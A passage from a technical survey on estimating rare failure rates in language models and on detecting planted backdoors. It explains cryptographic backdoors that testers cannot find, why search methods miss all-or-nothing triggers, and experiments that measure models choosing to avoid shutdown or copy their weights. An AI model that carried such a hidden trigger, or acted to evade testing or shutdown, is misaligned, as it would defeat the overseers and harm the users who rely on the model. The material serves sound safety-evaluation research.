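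Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that efficient inspectors can't recognize even from the weights, but only for two learning methods. One is random Fourier features, a network with a single hidden layer of cosine units whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In both, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the network honestly. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard. These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based kind. In the Fourier construction, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input it wants to trigger, so comparing one triggered input with its original reveals the key.

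These results are all about classifiers, and the stronger ones don't extend to networks trained in the usual way, by adjusting the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept and leave backdoors that survive such training as an open problem. But they think the signature method is simple enough to be a practical attack, and they show that a network only a few layers deep can do some signature checks. A trigger of six random tokens is enough to escape the company's test, so a backdoor in a language model doesn't need to check signatures.

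Srivastava gives a cryptographic theorem in which every deployment query is a trigger and the tester almost never sees one. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if a function stored in the model turns π into x. The deployment system holds a trapdoor, a secret that lets it work backwards from any x to a matching π. The tester has neither the trapdoor nor the function. Srivastava stresses that the tester must not be able to compute the function, because otherwise they could make a trigger by picking any π and calculating x. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't help the tester forge one.

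Even with the function hidden, the proof misses a case. One-way functions are hard to reverse on random inputs, but they can still have a few predictable input-output pairs. Basic RSA, a widely used trapdoor function, maps 1 to 1 whatever the key is, so a tester who tried 1 for both parts of the trigger would set off any backdoor built on it. The theorem therefore needs a function without guessable pairs, a condition that Srivastava doesn't state. If the tester can't compute the function anyway, a secret random string works just as well as the trigger, and the proof then needs only the counting argument.

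### Detection as a hypothesis test

A company that can examine the weights or the training data might hope for a detector that works against every backdoor. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether such a detector can exist. In their setting, a coin flip decides whether an attacker replaces some of the training samples with samples from another distribution. The detector is given the trained model and some clean data and must determine whether the samples were replaced, which random guessing would get wrong half the time.

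They prove that if there are infinitely many possible training samples, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half against every attack, even if it sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. For a finite number of possible samples, they calculate a minimum training set size. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, would take at least 10⁹⁴² training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten samples.

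The proof resembles the counting argument, with secret sets of training samples in place of secret triggers. Suppose clean samples are drawn uniformly from a huge set. The attacker secretly picks a smaller but still huge subset and draws the poisoned samples from it. As long as no poisoned sample comes up twice, the poisoned data look just like clean data to anyone who doesn't know the subset. Repeats become likely only when the number of poisoned samples approaches the square root of the subset's size.

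This limit applies to the worst case, and real data are far from it. The proof treats every image as equally likely, including pure noise, whereas pictures of digits are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible images. The limit also disappears if the attacker uses samples that clean data could never contain, because a single one can then reveal the attack. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work against particular kinds of backdoor, and argue that a detector's designers should state which kinds they assume.

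They also criticize how researchers evaluate detectors. Almost all the published defenses they reviewed had been tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate reported for clean ones. A scanner that flags every model would get a perfect score on such a test.

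## Forecasting unseen failures from output probabilities

A tester who measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure, learns something from every query, even when none fails. Two queries that are each sent once without failing look the same in a count of failures, but one may have had an elicitation probability of 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 20 billion. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the highest measured probabilities to forecast how much higher the probabilities will get in a larger set of queries.

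### Measuring how close a query came to failing

A tester who sends each query 100 times and counts failures can't measure failure rates much below 1%. Some of the queries with the highest counts will also have failed more often than usual by chance.

Token probabilities let a tester detect much rarer failures than sampling does. The tester writes an answer that would count as a failure, such as "I searched the web and found three sources", and has the model compute the probability of each token given the query and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model's answer starts with exactly those words. This takes one pass through the model because the model doesn't have to generate anything. It requires a downloaded checkpoint or an interface that returns token probabilities.

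The probability of a fixed sentence usually underestimates the probability of a failure, because the model can word the same failure in other ways. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences for most of their experiments. In others, they measured the probability of one informative keyword, given that the model had already written the words before it. This gives higher probabilities but assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. Angell and colleagues see the hand-written targets as a limitation and estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead.

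For failures like the false search claims, measuring token probabilities can take far fewer queries than waiting for a failure. If the checkpoint has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 50,000 on every query, a tester who could measure it would learn p from a handful of queries instead of about 150,000. If the fixed sentence accounts for only a tenth of the false claims, the tester would measure 2 in a million, which is too low but still shows that the problem exists.

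### Extending a straight line

Most failures are spread less evenly, and a few queries carry much of the risk. To forecast how bad the worst queries will be, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability e into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log e),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.2 when e is 1 in 10,000, −1.5 when it is 1% and 0.4 when it is 50%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, known as the survival probability. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of S is a straight line:

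log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which says that under fairly general conditions the highest of many random draws follows one of three kinds of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail of this form. Jones and colleagues expect this tail here by analogy with the scaling laws for training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises, but the analogy is only a reason to try a straight line and doesn't prove that it fits.

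The tester ranks the m test queries by score and gives the i-th highest a survival probability of i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares then fits the line to the ten highest scores. For a deployment of n queries, the tester needs Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. There S equals 1/n, so log S is −log n, and

−log n = a · Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b in the parentheses, which does not follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an independent test of the method, has log n + b instead. The forecast probability is then e = exp(−exp(−Q)).

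Suppose a tester measures e for 999 queries and none of them fails. The highest value is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the ten scores lie exactly on a line. The survival probabilities at its two ends are 1/1,000 and 10/1,000, and the scores are −2.220 and −2.626. The line through them has

a = (log 0.001 − log 0.01) / (−2.220 + 2.626) ≈ −5.68

b = log 0.001 − 5.68 × 2.220 ≈ −19.52.

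For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41 and e is about 1.7%. The printed minus sign is probably a misprint, because with it the formula would put the top query in 1,000 at 99%, although its measured value was 1 in 10,000.

In this example, going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 raised e from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, which divided the exponent by 1.5. If the points stay on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

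### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, and its forecast is the probability that corresponds to Q(n). The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − e(x₁)) · (1 − e(x₂)) · … · (1 − e(xₙ)).

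The third quantity is behavior frequency, which here means the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. The forecast is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) reaches the threshold.

The table continues the example, assuming that the line holds all the way.

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
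| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |
| 10,000,000 | 16% | almost 100% |

Averaging the elicitation probability e along the line gives a failure rate p of about 1.3 in a million, or 13 failures in a day of 10 million queries. About one query in 2.6 million would have an e above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

The rule of three would let the same tester claim only that p is below 3 in 1,000, or fewer than 30,000 failures a day. But that bound needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, while the forecast of 13 failures depends almost entirely on such an assumption. About nine-tenths of the 13 would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the test set has hardly any of those. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the tenth-highest value had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for the worst query of the day would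 fall from 16% to about 2%, even though the test results would look worse.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used machine-written requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. They removed requests that contained the keyword and split the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

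A second set of experiments tested for power-seeking and similar behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and chose between two answers to each of 107 questions. In 41 questions it could gain power, in 33 it could avoid being shut down, and in 33 it could copy its weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that it chose the misaligned answer.

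The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of queries above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

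The straight line's error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is far from precise, but the log-normal method is off by a factor of 250. The log-normal method also underestimates the worst-query risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. The exact value of Q(n) would be below the highest of n scores about 63% of the time, so the line's 34% means that it tends to overestimate the risk.

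When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The rest may have been very wrong. When they forecast from 1,000 queries to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 powers of ten. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the others were off by a factor of about 300 or more on average.

The small errors for misaligned answers were measured partly on questions where some system prompt had already made the model favor the misaligned answer during the evaluation. On the remaining questions, where a forecast is most useful, the error in worst-query risk was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not match how a model behaves in open-ended use.

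Their misuse results mostly concern fixed sentences, but an attacker has no reason to require exact wording. A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest value from the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest value rose from below one half in evaluation to above one half in deployment.

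Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, drew both sets of queries from the same distribution, and gave no error bars for their forecasts. One day of the assistant's traffic is 100 times the size of the planned test, which is within the range they tried, but a year of traffic is 36,500 times the size, well outside it.

### When the line fails

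Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, which are more natural than prompts a model writes to order. They scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, so it made them look safer than they were.

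Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast errors to several causes. Fitting a line to ten random scores adds noise and, with the usual ranking formula, tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test misses a rare kind of high-risk query that occurs in deployment, the forecast is too low. To study this last case, they told a small model to keep a password secret and mixed a few computer-optimized attacks into ordinary attempts to extract it. The attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

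To fix this, they fine-tuned the model until its highest scores followed the line, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training data included the rare attacks, and they tested only on kinds of prompt that the model had seen in training. A company could use this method against a known kind of attack, but someone looking for an unknown kind would have no examples to train on.

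Angell and colleagues reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. They report that the risks measured on the evaluation set closely predicted the worst risks in the deployment set. However, the deployment set was little more than twice as large, and nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, so the forecast required little extrapolation.

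The same rewordings show that elicitation probability can change sharply between close paraphrases. Phi-4 had about a 1-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. One rewording, which another model wrote without trying to get around the refusal, raised that chance to 19%. Even in a model without a backdoor, testing one version of a question can reveal very little about how the model will respond to similar versions.

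### A certain lower bound for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, leaving aside which queries arrive. A tester can send the prompt many times and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for this probability, but the lower end is zero if none of the sampled answers is harmful. Their method can give a lower bound above zero even then, and the bound needs no confidence level.

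The method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. Suppose one path has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.5, and the text generated so far is already harmful. The model then has at least a 0.15% chance of giving a harmful answer to this prompt. A separate harmful path with a probability of 0.05% would raise this lower bound to 0.2%. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the search can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

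A random search would spend most of its effort on harmless text. Nazeri and colleagues therefore compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, and prioritize likely branches whose activations resemble the harmful ones. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the bound will be low but still correct.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer containing one of three listed words counted as harmful. At temperature 1, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens allowed about 70 short answers. None was harmful, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, that bound was below 1 in 10¹⁸, so the result applies only to the temperature tested.

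The upper bound still comes from Clopper–Pearson, so the new method can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but can't certify that it is safe. Its lower bound is also much weaker than the one from sampling once failures are common enough to appear in the samples. When Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to a question about robbing banks in 8.6% of samples, Clopper–Pearson gave a lower bound of 2.4%. The tree search gave 4 in a billion, about six million times lower.

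The method needs token probabilities, activations, and a grader that can judge unfinished answers. It applies only to failures that later text cannot undo, which rules out many cases of vulnerable code because a later line can fix the vulnerability. The bound's accuracy also depends on the grader's. For example, if the grader flags any answer that contains a listed word, the method adds the probability of a refusal containing that word to the total.

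The tester has to multiply a prompt's bound by that prompt's share of the traffic to get a lower bound on p. That share is tiny for most long prompts. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to whole distributions of prompts.

### Forecasts and bounds for a hidden trigger

Suppose the tester scores 100,000 logged queries for vulnerable code, first on a clean model and then on the checkpoint with the six-token backdoor. If the two models behave identically when the trigger is absent, their elicitation probabilities are the same, and so are the ten highest scores, the line and the forecast. The backdoored model's elicitation probability jumps to nearly 1 on queries with all six tokens, but the chance that the logs contain one is below 10⁻²⁰.

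If that forecast were 13 failures a day, as in the worked example, and the attacker put the trigger into 1% of the assistant's queries, the actual number would be about 100,000 a day. Extreme value theory doesn't prevent this error, because it describes what happens as a sample grows without limit. No sample of feasible size is likely to include the trigger and so change the fitted line.

Scores may still help with a backdoor that responds weakly to part of its trigger. If two of the six trigger tokens raised the elicitation probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, 100,000 sampled answers would probably all look normal, while the token probabilities would show an outlier. But the tester would need some prompts containing those two tokens, and would have to guess the planted behavior well enough to write an answer and score it.

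Nazeri and colleagues' bounds also hold for the backdoored checkpoint, but each applies to a single prompt, because the tree contains every possible answer to that prompt and nothing else. For a programming question without the six tokens, the true probability of the planted answer is close to zero, so any valid lower bound is too. If the tester had a programming question with all six tokens, one ordinary answer would probably reveal the vulnerability.

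## Importance sampling and splitting for very rare failures

A random draw will practically never produce a programming question with all six trigger tokens, and the queries behind many ordinary failures are also rare. In importance sampling, a tester draws queries from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Multilevel splitting moves queries towards failure in stages. With n queries, both methods can measure probabilities far below 1 in n, but only if the tester has some way to tell where the failures are.

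### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester wants the behavior frequency p under a distribution D but draws queries from another distribution, R. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for p by R(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ D(x) · e(x) = Σ R(x) · [D(x)/R(x)] · e(x).

The right-hand side is an average over queries drawn from R, so the tester draws n queries from R, gives each failure the weight D(x)/R(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. A failure on a query that is 50 times as common under R as under D counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over repeated tests) as long as R gives some probability to every query that can occur under D and fail.

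Suppose programming questions make up 1% of the company's logs, and a checkpoint fails on 1 in 500 of them and never fails on other queries. Then p is 2 in 100,000. The tester draws half of the queries from the programming questions and half from everything else. Programming questions are now 50 times as common as in the logs, so each failure has a weight of 1/50.

| 100,000 queries | Drawn from the logs | Half programming questions |
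|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/50 |
| Average estimate of p | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Standard error | 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 |

The variance is 50 times lower, so the tester could match the ordinary test's precision with 2,000 queries. The ideal R would contain only queries that always fail, in the same proportions as in D. Every weight would then equal p, and one query would give p exactly. But building such an R requires knowing all the failures in advance.

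A tester can apply importance sampling to the answers when, as with the false search claims, no choice of queries makes the failure more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

A poor choice of R usually gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the tester is confident that failures come from programming questions and draws only 1 query in 10,000 from other topics, but the checkpoint fails only on those other topics, again with p at 2 in 100,000. A test of 100,000 queries then includes about ten that could fail, each with a chance of about 1 in 50,000. About one test in 5,000 finds a failure, which has a weight of 9,900 and gives an estimate of 9.9%. The other tests find no failures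 and estimate p as zero. The estimates average to the correct p, so the method is still unbiased, but no single test gives a useful answer.

After a clean test, the usual confidence interval has no width, because it is based on how much the weighted results vary and they are all zero. The tester therefore gets no warning from it. The density-ratio rule gives a valid bound, which is that p is below about 3w/n if no weight exceeds w. Since the probabilities in D and R both add up to 1, w can't be less than 1, so importance sampling can't improve on the rule of three after a clean test unless the tester assumes something about where the failures are. In the half-and-half test, w is 1.98 and the bound almost doubles, from 3 to 6 in 100,000.

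### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting comes from statistical physics. It requires a score that shows how close each query came to failing, such as the probability of a particular bad answer. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the score, and a query fails when it reaches the last level, then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

Each factor can be large enough to measure with an ordinary sample. The tester might draw 1,000 queries, take their median score as L₁, discard the lower half and duplicate the upper half. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies, such as replacing one token, and rejects any change that lowers a score below L₁. Other changes are accepted at rates that keep queries scoring at least L₁ in the same relative proportions as in D. The median of the new scores becomes L₂, and the process repeats until queries start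 to trigger the failure.

Each round halves the probability, so 30 rounds reach a probability of 0.5³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the 1,000 queries in each round were independent, the typical error would be √(30/1,000), or 17% of the true value. Plain sampling would take about 36 billion queries to match that precision. With 900 random changes to each query in each round, splitting would take about 27 million.

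The difficult part is making the 1,000 queries independent. If the random changes are too small or too few, the queries remain near-copies of a few ancestors, and the estimate is much less precise than the formula implies. Splitting also needs scores that rise gradually towards failure.

### Four estimators on small models

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested such methods in October 2024. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. Most tokens were drawn independently. They counted an input as a failure if the model's most likely next token was a particular target token.

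The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. Up to 256 tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, served as targets. The estimators could use only about 2¹⁶ inputs (65,536), too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the four estimators use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the target:

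- Token search (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination.
- Walk search (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors inputs with a high target score. It can find combinations, and is adapted from a method for writing jailbreaks.

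The other two use activation extrapolation. They record the model's internal activations or token scores on ordinary inputs and estimate how often more extreme values would occur, without looking for an input that produces the target:

- Recombination (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) splits each final-layer activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It pairs every part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and reports the share that would produce the target.
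- The normal fit (Gaussian Logit Difference) measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and estimates how often the gap would close.

Recombination assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent. If they are, and both contribute equally to the target, it needs only about 1/√p inputs, or 32,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁹. If only one part contributes, it has no advantage over plain sampling. With many more inputs, its accuracy stopped improving and remained below that of the search methods. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

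The measure of accuracy was a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both search methods did better on average than recombination, which did better than the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Token search was best on the one-layer model and walk search on the two larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Even the best method on the four-layer model had an average loss of 1.48, the same as if every estimate were about four times too low or every estimate were about 11 times too high.

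This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happened often. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that replaced zeros with a small positive number. They fitted the formula to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a real model would not have.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison in July 2026 without this adjustment. Their loss is

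∫ (t − p)(t + c)^(−α) dt, from the true probability p to the estimate,

with a further weight that makes the same relative error cost about the same for rare and very rare tokens. The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs nearly five times as much, and without c the loss is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

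They also added a splitting method that changes activations instead of text, because activations can be changed in small continuous steps. It starts with 2,000 final-layer activations from real inputs and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-scoring other token. At each level, it keeps the top 40%, copies them, and makes up to 900 small random changes to each copy. It uses a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to 65,536 real activations to decide which changes are plausible.

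The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, adjusted estimates | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Heavier penalty for underestimates (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk search | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Token search | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombination | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

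Without the adjustment, both search methods do worse than recombination, largely because they often estimate zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved recombination's results. Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, although it nearly ties with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates count more, recombination does best because it tends to overestimate.

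For a safety test, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. Multiplying the splitting estimates by a safety factor would do little to correct those that are more than a thousand times too low. How often such errors occur depends on the fitted distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the standard settings. Using a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, raised that share to 92%.

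The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability is typically off by about half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat recombination at every model size under equal penalties, but it kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

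Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination for each target token. Both methods may also count activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behavior. Like Wu and Hilton, they tested only single-token outputs from small models, a much simpler case than an assistant that writes hidden vulnerabilities into working code.

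### Learning which questions fail

Importance sampling has also worked on larger models when the inputs are simple enough to describe with a few variables. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, ICML) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b-low and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on school math problems built from nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each model answered a question several times and counted as failing when its majority answer was wrong.

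The failures were concentrated on certain values. For example, gpt-oss-20b-low often got 84 × 2/7 wrong but handled most other fractions well. To find such values, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. It fills the blanks at random, checks which questions the model gets wrong, and shifts the distribution for each blank a tenth of the way towards the values in those questions. After ten rounds, it draws many more questions that the model gets wrong than uniform sampling would.

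A distribution learned this way can become too narrow and miss failures elsewhere. Kim and colleagues therefore mix in a share λ of the original distribution, between 10% and 50%, which also keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a test of n queries from the mixture that finds no failures still gives an upper bound of at most 30/n on the failure rate.

They measured savings by how many more queries uniform sampling would need for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a question template about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per question. With four answers per question, the same model and template saved only 6%. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of answers with λ = 0.1, the median saving was a factor of about 2.8, and six combinations exceeded ten. Savings tended to be larger when failures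 were rarer and more concentrated.

The 99% confidence intervals are based on a normal approximation. To check them, Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate on 100 sample sets, and they calculated savings only where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference value. This check is fairly weak, because a method whose intervals were right only 97% of the time would still pass about 42% of the time.

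"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest failure rate that the study estimated from observed failures was about 17 in 100,000. The method learns from failures, so where none appeared, the study instead gives an ordinary binomial bound of 0.53 in 100,000. That is the correct two-sided 99% bound for a million independent queries. However, an appendix gives a budget of only 100,000 queries for the combinations with no failures. The bound would then be 5.3 in 100,000, which is too high to establish five nines.

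The templates are also small enough for a tester to ask every possible question. Multiplying the number of options for each blank gives between 80,000 and about 231,000 questions per template. The method would be more valuable for sets of inputs too large to list in full, but the experiments didn't include any.

### A test distribution wide enough for every input

Wu and Hilton hope that better estimators could eventually catch a model that behaves well only while being tested. They suggest building a test distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The tester would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior on that distribution, and a result above zero would show that some input can cause it.

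For the downloaded checkpoint, the tester could put six random tokens in front of each logged programming question. If the backdoor works whenever its six tokens appear consecutively and in order, each test query contains the trigger with probability 1 in 50,000⁶, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁹. The trigger can now appear in testing, so the density ratio w is finite. But if the attacker sends the trigger in 1% of deployment queries, w is about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and the tester would need an upper bound on p below about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ just to get a bound below 1 after multiplying by w.

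The estimator would have to distinguish a probability of 6 × 10⁻²⁹ from zero, whereas the experiments on small models stopped at 10⁻⁹. It would also have to exclude accidental failures, because at temperature 1 even a clean model gives every possible answer some probability. If a clean model had a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of writing the same vulnerability by accident, that would add over 100 million times as much to the estimate as the backdoor does. Wu and Hilton therefore say that catastrophe must be defined so strictly that a model could never meet the definition by accident.

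### When nothing leads towards the trigger

Search works when getting part of the trigger right changes something the tester can measure. Suppose each correctly placed token slightly raised the probability of the vulnerable code. The tester could try all 50,000 tokens in each of the six positions and find the trigger in at most 300,000 queries. If nothing measurable changes until all six tokens are right, there are 1.6 × 10²⁸ combinations to try.

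These search methods all fail on an all-or-nothing trigger. Token search and walk search follow changes in the score, but a prompt with five correct trigger tokens scores no higher than a prompt with none. The cross-entropy method learns from failures and has none to start with. Splitting moves towards ordinary programming questions that are more likely than others to produce vulnerable code, because they score higher, but these questions have nothing to do with the trigger. If the scores and gradients are the same as in a clean model, the counting proof still limits the chance that any of these searches will find the trigger.

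Activation extrapolation methods don't need to find the trigger, but the two that did best in the experiments, recombination and activation splitting, can't detect this backdoor either. They use only activations from sampled inputs and the final step that turns activations into token scores. If a clean model and a backdoored one share that final step and have the same activations whenever the trigger is absent, each method gives the same estimate for both models.

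A search is much more likely to find a less strict backdoor, such as those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models that responded to parts of a trigger.

### Estimating a probability without finding an input

Estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, so a search would fail and importance sampling would estimate zero. But anyone who knows how the model works can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of the chosen hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

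Wu and Hilton use this example to argue for estimators that analyze how a model computes its answers. Such estimators could also help make models safer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training it to lower an estimate that needs no examples of bad inputs could reduce failures that nobody has found.

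Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others for much simpler networks, which are wide and have random weights. It estimates the networks' outputs without running them on sampled inputs, and it can be more accurate than sampling, including for some rare events. But it relies on the weights being random and the inputs following a known formula, and neither is true of a trained language model.

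For a planted trigger, treating the hash as random can make the estimated probability badly wrong. Suppose the checkpoint hashes the first six tokens of each query and writes vulnerable code if the result equals a stored number. Someone who finds this check in the weights might again estimate the chance of a match as 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But the attacker got the stored number by hashing the secret trigger, so at least one of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token strings must match. If every test query starts with six random tokens, the true probability is about 6 × 10⁻²⁹, nearly 49 powers of ten higher than the estimate. If the attacker had picked the stored number at random, almost certainly no six-token string would match and the true probability would be zero. The estimate would be the same in both cases, because the weights don't show where the number came from.

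## Sampling a model for traces of its own trigger

The counting proof assumes that the tester's queries don't depend on the secret trigger. That assumption can fail when a model was trained on poisoned examples. If the model has memorized some of them, it can write out the trigger, and a tester who sends the model's own text back to it is then using queries that depend on the trigger.

If 1% of a model's outputs contain its trigger, 299 independent outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it, regardless of how long the trigger is or how many triggers are possible.

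### Getting the model to write the user's message

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models only the text up to the marker that opens the user's message. The models then wrote the user's message themselves, and often produced a close copy of a poisoned training example, including the trigger, question and planted answer. This is easy to do with a downloaded checkpoint, but harder with a hosted service that inserts the markers itself.

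They collected 510 outputs from each model, varying the decoding settings and the random seed. One output came from greedy decoding and nine from beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 were random samples at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5, most of them drawn only from the more likely tokens at each step.

The table compares how often the triggers appeared in these outputs with how often they would appear in random text, again assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

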